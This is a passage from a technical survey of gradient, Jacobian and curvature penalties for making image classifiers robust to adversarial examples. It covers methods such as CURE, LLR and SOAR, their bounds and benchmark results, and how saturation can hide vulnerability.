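| Score slopes 3 and −1, 90% confident | 0.16 | 10 | 32 |
| Score slopes 3 and −1, 99.9% confident | 0.000016 | 10 | 32 |
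| Score slopes 8 and 4, 90% confident | 0.16 | 80 | 32 |

The loss-gradient penalty is ten thousand times smaller in the second case than in the first. Some reduction is justified, because a more confident model with the same slopes is further from changing its prediction. But if the scores are linear, the distance to the boundary grows only about threefold, from 0.55 to 1.73. In the third case, both slopes are 5 higher, which changes neither the probabilities nor the boundary. Only the Jacobian penalty rises, so it can penalise a network for a harmless difference in slopes.

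The probability factor can even reverse the direction in which the penalty pushes a weight. In a model with one weight w, one input x = 1 and correct-class probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-wx})$, the input gradient of the loss is −(1 − p)w. At w = 0.5 the model is 62% confident, and lowering w shrinks the gradient. At w = 2 it is 88% confident, and *raising* w shrinks the gradient, because 1 − p falls faster than w grows. The decision boundary stays at x = 0 throughout. A Jacobian penalty on this model would always push w towards zero.

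Penalising the Jacobian costs more. The loss is a single number and needs one backward pass to the input, whereas the Jacobian needs one for each class. Jakubovitz and Giryes argued that the class-difference penalty is costlier still, since it has K(K − 1)/2 terms, or 4,950 for 100 classes. But those terms don't need separate backward passes. Expanding the squares gives

$$\sum_{j,k}\|\nabla_x z_j-\nabla_x z_k\|_2^2=2K\,\|J\|_F^2-2\,\Big\|\sum_k\nabla_x z_k\Big\|_2^2,$$

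so the same K gradients are enough for both penalties. The identity also shows that the class-difference penalty is a Jacobian penalty minus the part of the gradients that all classes share.

Random projections make the Jacobian penalty much cheaper. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Jacobian Norm with Selective Input Gradient Regularization*, credit Hoffman and colleagues (2019) with an efficient approximation of this kind. The idea is to draw a random vector v with one entry per class, where the entries are independent with mean zero and variance one, and to differentiate the single number $v^{\top}z$. One backward pass gives $J^{\top}v$, and

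$$\mathbb{E}_v\,\|J^{\top}v\|_2^2=\|J\|_F^2,$$

because products of different entries of v average to zero and squares average to one. With 1,000 classes, this replaces 1,000 backward passes with one. A single estimate is noisy. If v is Gaussian, its standard deviation can be 1.4 times the true value, but the errors average out over many inputs and training steps.

Jakubovitz and Giryes justified their penalty with a bound on the smallest ℓ2 change that fools the network. To first order, this change is at least

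$$\frac{1}{\sqrt2\,\|J\|_F}\,\min_{k\ne c}\,(z_c-z_k).$$

Shrinking all the scores lowers the penalty without making the network more robust, but the ordinary loss discourages this because smaller scores mean lower confidence.

Their experiments compared the three penalties under DeepFool, an attack that treats the boundaries between classes as flat, steps towards the nearest one and repeats until the prediction changes. The table gives the average size of the change DeepFool needed, as a percentage of the image's ℓ2 length.

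| Penalty | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.7% | 1.2% |
| Loss gradient | 23.4% | 1.4% |
| Class differences | 29.0% | 2.1% |
| Jacobian | 34.2% | 3.4% |

The Jacobian penalty lowered accuracy on unaltered MNIST images from 99.1% to 98.4% and raised it slightly on CIFAR-10. It also performed best under FGSM. Under the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes a few influential pixels at a time, it performed best on CIFAR-10 but worse than the loss-gradient penalty on MNIST. DeepFool chooses its steps from score gaps and score gradients, the quantities in the bound above, so it tests the theory directly but narrowly. The main comparison did not include PGD.

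On MNIST, penalising the Jacobian norm at the original images also lowered it at images altered by DeepFool, though by a smaller factor. With the penalty, the average norm fell from 0.14 to 0.03 at the original images and from 0.19 to 0.055 at the altered ones. Jakubovitz and Giryes also tried evaluating the penalty at perturbed inputs, but got their best results at the original ones.

### Ross and Doshi-Velez's experiments

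Ross and Doshi-Velez ran the best-known early test of a loss-gradient penalty. They used three ten-class datasets: MNIST, the Street View House Numbers (SVHN) converted to greyscale, and notMNIST, which contains letters in many typefaces. The network had two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer of 1,024 units. They compared an undefended version with three defended ones, one trained with defensive distillation, one with adversarial training on FGSM examples at a perturbation size of 0.3, and one with a squared ℓ2 penalty on the loss gradient, computed by double backpropagation.

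They chose λ by testing a range of values on validation images. Among the values that kept at least 97% of normal accuracy, they took the one with the highest accuracy on FGSM examples made against other networks. The choice therefore favoured resistance to attacks transferred from other networks.

The gradient-regularised networks did well against such attacks on all three datasets. Adversarial training was sometimes slightly better at budgets up to 0.3, the value used in training, while the gradient penalty was generally better at larger budgets. The regularised networks appeared vulnerable in the white-box test, where FGSM used their own gradients, and the resulting examples fooled all the other networks equally well. On SVHN, combining the penalty with adversarial training gave the best white-box results, but the combined network was still vulnerable to examples made on a gradient-regularised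 network.

Ross and Doshi-Velez concluded that the penalty increases robustness at least as much as adversarial training. Their results support this for transferred FGSM examples, but not for an attacker who has the network's weights. The white-box attack was more effective than the transferred ones, which is the opposite of the usual sign of gradient masking, so the penalty had left the network with gradients an attacker could use. The distilled networks did show masking. Their FGSM gradients were so small that the computer rounded them to zero, leaving the images unchanged, and adversarial examples from other networks fooled them easily.

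FGSM and its targeted variant, which steps towards a chosen wrong class, were weak attacks by later standards. The accuracy tests took a single step using the cross-entropy gradient, without a random starting point. In 2019, Finlay and Oberman judged that gradient penalties had not yet been competitive with multi-step adversarial training.

With very large values of λ, networks were equally accurate on normal and attacked images because their accuracy on normal images had fallen. Ross and Doshi-Velez also tried penalising the gradient of a cross-entropy that replaces the true label with 1/K for every class. Its chain-rule factor is $p_k-1/K$, which doesn't vanish when the network is confident. This version did slightly worse under FGSM and sometimes destabilised training. FGSM uses the gradient of the ordinary loss, so the comparison favours a penalty on that gradient, and a stronger attack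 might have ranked the two penalties differently.

Ross and Doshi-Velez used this second penalty in a study with 11 people. They tested whether images altered until a network predicted a chosen wrong digit also looked like that digit to a person. Each participant saw 30 images, one for each original digit from each of three networks: undefended, distilled and gradient-regularised. JSMA produced the MNIST images, and the repeated targeted gradient attack produced the SVHN images. Participants gave the most plausible and second most plausible labels, or said that none was plausible.

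| Participants' judgement | Undefended | Distilled | Gradient-regularised |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: chose the attacker's digit | 2.0% | 0.0% | 16.4% |
| MNIST: mistake reasonable | 26.0% | 23.5% | 41.8% |
| SVHN: chose the attacker's digit | 40.0% | 1.7% | 46.3% |
| SVHN: mistake reasonable | 63.3% | 25.4% | 81.5% |

A mistake counted as reasonable if the participant listed the attacker's digit or found the image unrecognisable. The attacks on the regularised networks more often produced images that had changed class, which suggests that those networks had learned features closer to the ones people use. But the rates of unreasonable mistakes did not differ significantly from those of the undefended networks at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.07 and 0.08). The study also left out adversarially trained networks, so it can't show that the effect is specific to gradient penalties. It provides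 little evidence about robust accuracy because it didn't compare accuracy at a fixed budget.

### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Some recent work applies these penalties to general stability, without an attacker. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, used one to train vision-language-action models, which control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. They trained the model by trial and error in a simulator, rewarding it for completed tasks, and added the penalty

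$$\min\big\{\|\nabla_s\log\pi(a|s)\|_2^2,\;G_{\max}\big\},$$

where π(a|s) is the probability the model gives to action a after observing s. They call this Jacobian regularisation. But −log π(a|s) is the cross-entropy loss with the chosen action as the label, so this is a loss-gradient penalty, and with discrete actions it contains the same probability factor. The cap $G_{\max}$ stops very steep cases from dominating training. Above the cap, however, the penalty is constant and its derivative is zero, so it gives the model no incentive to flatten the steepest cases.

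The model trained with RobustVLA completed 82.5% of tasks when camera images were shifted, rotated, recoloured or partly hidden, compared with 80.8% for a similar training method without the penalty. RobustVLA also discourages abrupt changes in the model's actions between updates and adds noise during training, so the 1.7-point gain doesn't measure the effect of the gradient penalty alone. The main experiments tested image corruptions and random noise in the robot's movements, but not adversarial attacks.

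Martnishn (2026), in *DREG*, penalised each layer separately. If layer ℓ has weights W and activation function φ, and its i-th unit receives the input $u_i$, the penalty is

$$\frac1L\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_i \varphi'\big(u_i^{(\ell)}\big)^2\,\big\|W_i^{(\ell)}\big\|_2^2,$$

where L is the number of layers and $W_i$ is the row of weights leading into unit i. The inner sum is the squared Frobenius norm of that layer's own Jacobian. It needs only the weights and quantities from the forward pass, so it avoids the backward pass to the input. Gu and Rigazio had used a layer-by-layer approximation against adversarial examples in 2014. The Jacobian of a chain of layers is the product of the layers' Jacobians, so making every layer's norm small guarantees a small overall norm. The reverse doesn't hold, and the penalty can restrict layers whose effects would have cancelled.

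Martnishn compared six training methods in 960 runs of small fully connected networks on image, text, tabular and heart-signal data. Average accuracy was 76.7% with the layer-wise penalty, 76.4% with a loss-gradient penalty and 76.3% with no regularisation. The noisy tests used wrong training labels and random signal noise, and Martnishn warns against extending the results to adversarial perturbations without further tests.

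## What does penalising curvature add?

A curvature penalty is meant to keep the slope of the loss roughly constant between a training input and the points an attacker can reach from it. The idea came from studying networks that adversarial training had already made robust. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) took an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, a ResNet-18, and trained it for 20 more epochs (passes through the data) on adversarial examples made with DeepFool. Before and after this training, they estimated the eigenvalues of the input Hessian at 100 test images. Each of the 3,072 eigenvalues is the curvature of the loss along one direction. In the original network, a few eigenvalues were large and most were close to zero. The extra training greatly reduced the large ones.

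It also changed which attacks worked. The table gives robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

| Network | FGSM | DeepFool | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.0% | 11.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After adversarial fine-tuning | 61.0% | 57.5% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

FGSM is a weak attack on the original network because the gradient at the input poorly predicts the loss at the edge of the perturbation budget. On the fine-tuned network, a single step is almost as effective as twenty, as expected if the loss is nearly linear.

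Robust networks are more linear than ordinary ones. This is compatible with the account of Goodfellow and his co-authors, who blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear, because in their linear model the damage comes from the size of the total slope. An attacker gains little when the loss is both straight and shallow.

### How curvature shortens the distance to an adversarial example

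To find out whether low curvature itself protects a network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues assumed that the second-order expansion of the loss is exact and looked for r*, the smallest ℓ2 change that fools a two-class classifier. Let c be the loss gap, which is how far the loss must rise before the prediction changes. Let g be the input gradient, ν the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (assumed not to be negative) and u the unit vector in the direction of that largest curvature. Then

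$$\frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\Big(\sqrt{1+\tfrac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\Big)\;\le\;\|r^*\|\;\le\;\frac{|g^{\top}u|}{\nu}\Big(\sqrt{1+\tfrac{2\nu c}{(g^{\top}u)^2}}-1\Big).$$

The lower bound describes the worst case, in which the loss is steepest and most curved in the same direction, and the upper bound describes an attacker who moves along u. The two bounds are equal if g and u are parallel. On CIFAR-10, the cosine of the angle between g and u averaged 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after it, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

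Suppose an input has a loss of 0.1 (so c is 0.59), a gradient of length 0.2 and a cosine of 0.43. If the loss had no curvature, the nearest adversarial example would be 2.95 away.

| Largest curvature ν | Lower bound on distance | Upper bound on distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.97 | 2.68 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

The formula also shows that a gradient penalty alone cannot raise the upper bound above $\sqrt{2c/\nu}$, which is 1.09 for a curvature of 1. In this example, removing the gradient would raise the distance from at least 0.90 to 1.09, while removing the curvature but keeping the gradient would raise it to 2.95.

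These bounds hold for a quadratic loss. In a real network the curvature can change within the budget, and then neither bound is guaranteed. The paper also gives a simplified lower bound, $c/\|g\|-2\nu c^2/\|g\|^3$, but in this example it becomes negative once ν exceeds 0.034, so it is useful only for losses that are already nearly linear.

### CURE compares the gradient at two points

The natural quantity to penalise is the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is the squared Frobenius norm of the Hessian. Random vectors can estimate it, as they do for the Jacobian, so nobody needs to build the Hessian with its 9.4 million entries. The average of $\|Hz\|_2^2$ over random normal vectors z equals the sum, and two gradients are enough to approximate each product:

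$$Hz\approx\frac{\nabla L(x+hz)-\nabla L(x)}{h}.$$

Random directions would be wasteful, though, because the loss hardly bends along most of them. Moosavi-Dezfooli's group instead used one direction per image, the FGSM direction scaled to length 1, $z=\mathrm{sign}(g)/\|\mathrm{sign}(g)\|_2$. Earlier studies had found that the loss bends strongly along its gradient, and the cosine of 0.43 agrees with this. They took the sign because they were defending against ℓ∞ attacks, but using the gradient itself gave almost identical results. The penalty, which they called CURE, is

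$$\lambda\,\|\nabla L(x+hz)-\nabla L(x)\|_2^2 ,$$

where λ absorbs the division by h².

The step h sets the distance over which the slope has to stay constant. A tiny h would not work well for ReLU networks, whose scores are piecewise linear and so have second derivatives of zero almost everywhere. A larger step captures changes in slope between pieces. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues raised h from 0 to 1.5 over the first five epochs and then held it there. Their paper gives pixel values from 0 to 255, and on that scale a step of 1.5 would change each value by less than a thirtieth of a level. On a scale from 0 to 1, it would change each value by about seven levels, close to the eight levels allowed to the attacker. The 0 to 1 scale seems more likely, since they wanted to measure how the slope varies over a neighbourhood, not at a point.

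CURE penalises curvature but not slope, so the steep straight line in the earlier table of loss curves would incur no penalty, even though it leads to an adversarial example.

CURE fine-tunes a normally trained network for 20 epochs. The original results on CIFAR-10, under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, were as follows. The adversarial training figures come from Mądry's group, which used slightly different networks.

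| Network and test images | Normal training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller ResNet, unaltered images | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| Smaller ResNet, attacked images | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| Wide ResNet, unaltered images | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| Wide ResNet, attacked images | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

On SVHN at 12/255, CURE kept 28.4% robust accuracy under ten-step PGD, compared with 33% reported elsewhere for adversarial training. To check for gradient masking, Moosavi-Dezfooli's group attacked the wide CIFAR-10 network with 100-step PGD, which lowered robust accuracy only to 41.1%. SPSA, which estimates gradients from the network's outputs alone, was a weaker attack and left 44.5%, so the comparison showed no sign of gradient masking. Later evaluations with stronger attacks gave lower figures.

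"Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa" concludes that reduced curvature is the main way adversarial training works, not just a by-product. Its method, CURE, achieves most of adversarial training's robust accuracy without training on any attacked images, which supports a large role for curvature. This is weaker evidence that curvature acts alone, because penalising curvature can also limit the slope when the loss is cross-entropy.

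### LLR searches the whole budget

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, explained this link between curvature and slope while developing a different penalty, the local linearity regulariser (LLR). LLR is based on the largest error that the straight-line approximation makes anywhere within the budget:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big|L(x+\delta)-L(x)-g^{\top}\delta\big| .$$

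γ is similar to the linearisation error ω(ε) in Finlay and Oberman's guarantee, but it is measured at one input, while ω takes the worst case over all inputs. γ also counts losses below the line, which ω ignores. For the loss curve that starts very steeply and bends downwards, ω's one-sided error is 0 and γ is 2. That curve contains no adversarial example, but it has the shape that makes single-step attacks unreliable.

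An observation about adversarial training again motivated the penalty. Qin and colleagues trained wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 against PGD attacks with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps. With one or two steps, γ at 8/255 was around 10 and the trained networks had 0% robust accuracy under a strong attack. With four or more steps, γ was around 0.1 and robust accuracy was about 46%.

Each training step of LLR works like this:

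1. Start from a random change δ within the budget.
2. Compute how the approximation error changes with δ, and move δ uphill using Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes.
3. Return δ to the budget if it has left it, and repeat for a fixed number of steps.
4. Call the result $\delta_{\mathrm{LLR}}$ and update the weights to lower

$$L(x)+\lambda\,\gamma(\varepsilon,x)+\mu\,\big|\delta_{\mathrm{LLR}}^{\top}g\big| .$$

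A short search can miss the largest error, so the γ used in training is an underestimate.

LLR includes the last term because γ alone doesn't bound the loss. For every allowed δ, the loss changes by at most $|\delta^{\top}g|+\gamma(\varepsilon,x)$. A guarantee would require the largest value of $|\delta^{\top}g|$ over all allowed δ, which is ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. LLR penalises $|\delta^{\top}g|$ only at the δ where the linear approximation fits worst, so a steep slope in another direction could go unpenalised by this term.

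For cross-entropy, a small γ already restricts the slope to some extent. Qin and colleagues proved that

$$|\delta^{\top}g|\le\sqrt{\frac{2}{p_c}\big(\gamma(\varepsilon,x)+|e|\big)},$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of the correct class and e is the error of a quadratic approximation that treats the scores as linear functions of the input. If $p_c$ is 0.9, γ is 0.05 and e is negligible, the slope can change the loss by at most 0.33 within the budget. The reason is that cross-entropy is a curved function of the scores. If the scores moved quickly in a straight line, the loss would bend, so a loss that stays straight suggests scores that barely move. A network could still have a steep, straight loss if its scores bent in just the way needed to cancel the curve, and then e would be large.

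Removing the extra term lowered robust accuracy from 47.0% to 41.3% on ImageNet, but only from 51.1% to 49.4% on CIFAR-10.

The CIFAR-10 results below are for 28-layer wide ResNets at a perturbation budget of 8/255. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, trains a network to give similar outputs on clean and attacked images. The weaker attack takes 20 signed gradient steps. The stronger one targets every wrong class in turn with a margin loss, taking 200 steps from each of 20 random starting points.

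| Training | Unaltered images | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.1% | 56.8% | 48.8% |
| TRADES | 87.4% | 51.6% | 49.5% |
| LLR | 86.8% | 54.2% | 51.1% |

Adversarial training has the highest accuracy under the weaker attack but falls eight points to the lowest under the stronger one. LLR's accuracy falls by only three points, though its lead over TRADES is small.

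On ImageNet at 4/255, a 152-layer network had 47.0% robust accuracy with LLR and 39.7% with adversarial training, and it was also more accurate on unaltered images with LLR. These figures come from 1,000 test images and an attack that did not target each class separately, because that would have taken days with 1,000 classes. At 16/255, both methods had about 6% robust accuracy, and LLR was less accurate on unaltered images, at 51.2% against 64.1% for adversarial training.

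How much training time LLR saves depends on how few search steps it uses. On ImageNet at 4/255, it used two steps instead of adversarial training's 30, and training took 7 hours compared with 36 on 128 TPU cores. On CIFAR-10, it used 10 or 15 steps, about as many as ordinary adversarial training.

### SOAR bounds slope and curvature together

CURE and LLR both began with observations about trained networks. Ma, Faghri and colleagues (2020), in *SOAR*, started from the attacker's problem, as in the derivation of the gradient penalty, but kept the curvature term. They needed an upper bound on

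$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; g^{\top}\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta ,$$

and derived one in four steps.

1. They added a final entry of 1 to δ, giving δ′, and combined the Hessian and the gradient into one augmented matrix:

$$A=\begin{bmatrix}H & g\\ g^{\top} & 1\end{bmatrix},\qquad g^{\top}\delta+\tfrac12\delta^{\top}H\delta=\tfrac12\,\delta'^{\top}A\,\delta'-\tfrac12 .$$

2. They enlarged the attacker's region. Maximising a general quadratic over an ℓ∞ budget is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known. But a change to d values of at most ε each has an ℓ2 length of at most $\sqrt d\,\varepsilon$, so a maximum over the ℓ2 ball of that radius is at least as large. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255 the radius is 1.74.
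3. The squared length of δ′ is then at most $d\varepsilon^2+1$, so $\delta'^{\top}A\,\delta'$ is at most $d\varepsilon^2+1$ times the largest absolute eigenvalue of A.
4. The Frobenius norm of A is at least as large as that eigenvalue, and they estimated it by multiplying A by a random normal vector z.

The resulting bound on the attacked loss is

$$L(x)+\frac{d\varepsilon^2+1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_z\|Az\|_2-\frac12 .$$

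As in CURE, the difference between two gradients approximates the Hessian part of Az. One random vector per image was enough, because averaging over 100 vectors left the regularised loss almost unchanged.

The last step contains a small error. The average of $\|Az\|_2^2$ equals the squared Frobenius norm, but the average of $\|Az\|_2$ can be up to 20% below the Frobenius norm. The shortfall is greatest when one eigenvalue dominates, and it can make the supposed upper bound too low only in such cases.

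Enlarging the region in the second step has a much bigger effect. The ℓ2 ball allows an attacker to move a single colour value by 1.74, though the whole range is only 1. For a purely linear loss, enlarging the region replaces $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$ with $\sqrt d\,\varepsilon\|g\|_2$. These are equal if all the derivatives have the same size, but the second is 55 times larger if the loss depends on just one of the 3,072 values. Ma and colleagues measured the gap by running PGD in both regions. At the start of SOAR training, the average attacked loss was 76 in the ℓ∞ region and 112 in the ℓ2 ball. By the end it was 7 and 20, so the loss in the relaxed problem was almost three times the loss in the real one.

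The augmented matrix also loosens the bound somewhat. If the loss is perfectly flat, the only non-zero entry in A is the 1 in its corner, but the bound still allows the loss to rise by about 1.5 at the full budget, even with the exact norm of A. Bounding the gradient and curvature terms separately would give zero. Ma and colleagues preferred the combined matrix because the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature generally differ, and separate bounds allow for an attacker moving at full strength in both directions at once. This argument is weaker for networks in which the two directions nearly coincide, as they did after adversarial fine-tuning in the CURE experiments.

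SOAR evaluates its penalty at a point near the original image. It reaches that point with a random step and then a signed gradient step, staying within half the budget, and applies the bound around it with the other half. Ma and colleagues did this because networks penalised at the original images became almost completely confident, which made the penalty ineffective. The smaller region around the new point doesn't reach the far side of the attacker's original region, so the bound no longer covers every allowed change. SOAR also measures curvature using a gradient difference over a step of only 0.01, but treats it as constant across the half-budget ball, whose radius of 0.87 is almost ninety times as long.

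SOAR was also difficult to train. It needed a pretrained network, a limit on the size of the penalty's gradient, and a ResNet-10 without batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network during training. SOAR used four backward passes per batch, compared with 11 for ten-step adversarial training, but an epoch on a wide ResNet took 26.5 minutes, compared with 19 for adversarial training. The number of passes therefore understates the training time for a penalty that trains through input gradients.

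Ma and colleagues also trained the same small network with the first-order penalty, $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$. Under 20 steps of PGD, this network had 32% robust accuracy and the SOAR network had 56%, but under a margin-loss attack in the same paper, the network with the first-order penalty had the higher robust accuracy.

### Penalising the curvature of the scores

The curvature of the cross-entropy loss shrinks when a network becomes very confident, just as its gradient does. Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, avoided this by measuring the curvature of the score differences. They extended the guarantee of Hein and Andriushchenko, which uses the steepest slope near the input. Let f be the lead of the predicted class over the other class in a two-class network, and let $K_R$ be the largest operator norm of the Hessian of f within a radius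 R. This norm is the largest change in the gradient of f per unit of movement, with the gradient measured in the dual norm. Any adversarial change δ then satisfies

$$\|\delta\|\;\ge\;\max_{R>0}\,\min\Big\{R,\ \frac{f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_*+\tfrac R2K_R}\Big\}.$$

Suppose the lead is 2, its slope at the input is 3 and $K_R$ is 8 at every radius. A straight-line calculation puts the boundary at a distance of 0.67, while the bound guarantees 0.43. If we used the same information only to limit the steepest slope, the earlier theorem would guarantee 0.35, because it would apply the slope reached at the end of the attacker's path to the whole path. Unlike the CURE bounds, this result does not require the function to be quadratic, but it does require the maximum curvature over a neighbourhood, which nobody can compute exactly for a large network.

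The training penalty simplifies the problem by using only the curvature at the training input. For each wrong class, it adds the slope of the correct class's lead over that class and the operator norm of that lead's Hessian. To find the norm, Mustafa and colleagues used ten steps of gradient ascent to search for the direction that maximises $\|Hv\|$. Multiplying the Hessian by a vector exactly takes about as much computation as ordinary backpropagation, so they didn't need finite differences. But with ten classes there are nine wrong ones, so the search takes 90 steps per image. They also replaced ReLU with Swish, a smooth activation function, because a second derivative at a single point is useless for a ReLU network.

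They compared this penalty with its gradient-only version and with adversarial training on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of small clothing images. The attacks used 50-step PGD with ten restarts and either a cross-entropy or a margin loss. On MNIST, all three methods did well up to a perturbation size of 4 (presumably in ℓ2), and the curvature penalty did best beyond that. On Fashion-MNIST, it beat the gradient penalty but was worse than adversarial training up to the same size. The results are preliminary and the datasets are easy, but the comparison with the gradient penalty is useful because the two differ only in the curvature term.

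Mustafa and colleagues also tested CURE's choice of direction. In an undefended MNIST network, the curvature along the gradient was often well below the maximum they found by searching. This is consistent with the CURE paper, because a cosine of 0.43 guarantees only that the gradient direction captures at least 43% of the largest eigenvalue. CURE can therefore leave more strongly curved directions unpenalised, although the CURE paper reports that the estimated Frobenius norm of the whole Hessian fell during training.

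### Curvature in work from 2026

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, use input curvature to control single-step adversarial training instead of adding it to the loss. Such training can suddenly fail, leaving a network that resists FGSM but not PGD, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. Their warning signal, PertAlign, is the cosine of the angle between the input gradient before the attack step and the input gradient after it. For a small step of size α in direction v,

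$$1-\mathrm{PertAlign}\approx\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\frac{\|(Hv)_{\perp g}\|_2^2}{\|g\|_2^2},$$

where $(Hv)_{\perp g}$ is the part of Hv at right angles to the gradient. Training computes both gradients anyway, so the measurement is almost free. In one CIFAR-10 run PertAlign began to drop about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. But it cannot detect a loss that simply gets steeper in the direction of its gradient, because the angle doesn't change. It is a measure of one kind of bending, and a high value does not show that the loss is straight.

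Teymourian and colleagues choose the step size using a second measure, the slope of the loss along the FGSM direction after the step divided by the slope before it. They average this ratio over recent batches to get v, then set the largest allowed step to a base step divided by 1 − v, up to a maximum. A ratio of 0.5 doubles the base step, because a parabola whose slope halves over one step peaks after two. Where the loss bends down sharply, the attack stops sooner and is less likely to jump over the most damaging point.

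The activation function affects curvature too. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026), which concerns the stability of explanations for a network's predictions, lists smoother activations as a way to lower input curvature without an explicit penalty. Qin's group replaced ReLU with softplus, $\log(1+e^x)$, because their theory needs a smooth loss. In their 40-layer networks, this change alone raised robust accuracy from 46.9% to 49.8% with adversarial training but slightly lowered it with TRADES.

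Results in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Su and Zhu, 2026) suggest that an activation can be too smooth for a robust network to fit the data well. Yu and colleagues adversarially trained networks with activations of adjustable sharpness. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was highest when the activation's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. Plain softplus has a maximum of 0.25, so the best softplus-type activations were 16 to 40 times sharper. Yu and colleagues trained each setting once and explain the result through the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, not the inputs, so it doesn't identify a best level of input curvature.

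The table compares the four penalties and PertAlign, which is a monitor and adds nothing to the loss.

| Method | What it measures | Where it measures | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | Change in the loss gradient | Between the input and a point at distance h in the FGSM direction | Two backward passes for the penalty, against about ten for a strong training attack |
| LLR | Largest error of the straight-line approximation, plus the slope towards that point | Anywhere in the ℓ∞ budget that the search reaches | 2 to 15 search steps; 7 hours on ImageNet against 36 for adversarial training |
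| SOAR | Loss gradient and Hessian combined, along a random direction | Within 0.01 of a one-step adversarial point | Three forward and four backward passes; 26.5 minutes per epoch against 19 for adversarial training |
| Input-Hessian penalty | Slope and largest curvature of each score difference | At the training input | Ten search steps for each wrong class |
| PertAlign | Angle between two loss gradients | Between the start and end of a single-step attack | Almost none |

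## How can a network satisfy the penalty and stay vulnerable, and what reveals it?

A network can lower a gradient or curvature penalty without moving its decision boundary, either by becoming extremely confident in its predictions or by flattening its loss only where the penalty measures it. Detecting each of these behaviours requires a different test.

### Saturation

Ma and colleagues used logistic regression to show how confidence affects slope and curvature. The model gives class 1 the probability $p=1/(1+e^{-w^{\top}x})$. For an input that belongs to class 1, the input gradient and Hessian of the cross-entropy loss are

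$$g=(p-1)\,w,\qquad H=p(1-p)\,ww^{\top}.$$

As a network becomes more confident in the correct answer, the probability p it assigns to that answer approaches 1, so the loss's gradient factor, p − 1, and its curvature factor, p(1 − p), both shrink toward 0. Adding a curvature term to a gradient penalty therefore doesn't stop the network from satisfying the penalty by becoming more confident. When the network is confidently wrong, p is near 0 and the curvature factor still vanishes, but the gradient factor stays near its full size, so the gradient penalty still acts.

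Suppose w has length 1 and the input's score, $w^{\top}x$, is 2. The boundary, where the score is zero, is then at an ℓ2 distance of 2 from the input. Multiplying w by a constant doesn't move the boundary. The last two columns of the table compare the loss that the second-order expansion predicts at a distance of 3, beyond the boundary, with the true loss there.

| Weights multiplied by | Confidence | Gradient norm | Largest curvature | Predicted loss at distance 3 | True loss at distance 3 |
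|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.045 | 0.0025 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 1.31 |
| 5 | 99.995% | 0.00023 | 0.0011 | 0.006 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 99.9999998% | 0.000000021 | 0.00000021 | 0.000001 | 10.0 |

As in the earlier single-weight model, the gradient norm falls in both directions from a peak, which is now at a multiplier of about 0.64. The ordinary loss here always falls as the weights grow, and if the penalty is λ times the gradient norm with λ below 2, so does the total loss. With a stronger penalty, the weights shrink towards zero if the multiplier starts small enough, but they still grow if it starts at 1. CURE and SOAR both start from networks that ordinary training has already made confident.

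Mistakes on the training data limit this growth, because scaling up the weights raises both the loss and the gradient at every misclassified input. A network that classifies every training image correctly has no such limit. When Ma and colleagues applied SOAR's penalty at the original images, the network's average confidence on test images was 99.99%, compared with 98.1% after normal training and 70.3% after adversarial training.

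Defensive distillation reaches the same state in a different way. During training, it divides the scores by a constant called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. With a temperature of 10, the network needs scores ten times as large to be equally confident. Removing the division after training leaves the scores ten times too large, as in the last row of the table. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, report that Carlini and Wagner traced the defence's apparent robustness to these inflated scores and the near-zero loss they cause.

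Finlay and Oberman noted that a guarantee based on the steepest slope anywhere reveals this trick. As the probabilities approach 0 and 1, that slope grows without limit, so the guaranteed distance shrinks to zero. In the example, their simpler bound guarantees a distance of 0.57 at the original scale and 0.07 at ten times that scale, even though the gradient at the input has almost disappeared.

An attacker can get around saturation with a margin loss, because the scores keep the information that the probabilities have lost. In the example, the gradient of the score is w times the multiplier, so its length at a multiplier of 10 is 10. Lee and Chandrakasan tested two other remedies. One divides the scores by a constant before computing the loss. The other aims the attack at the second most likely class, t, and worked better in their white-box tests. When the correct class c has a probability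 near 1, the cross-entropy gradient for the target t is approximately

$$\nabla_x z_c-\nabla_x z_t ,$$

which is the gradient of the margin between the two classes.

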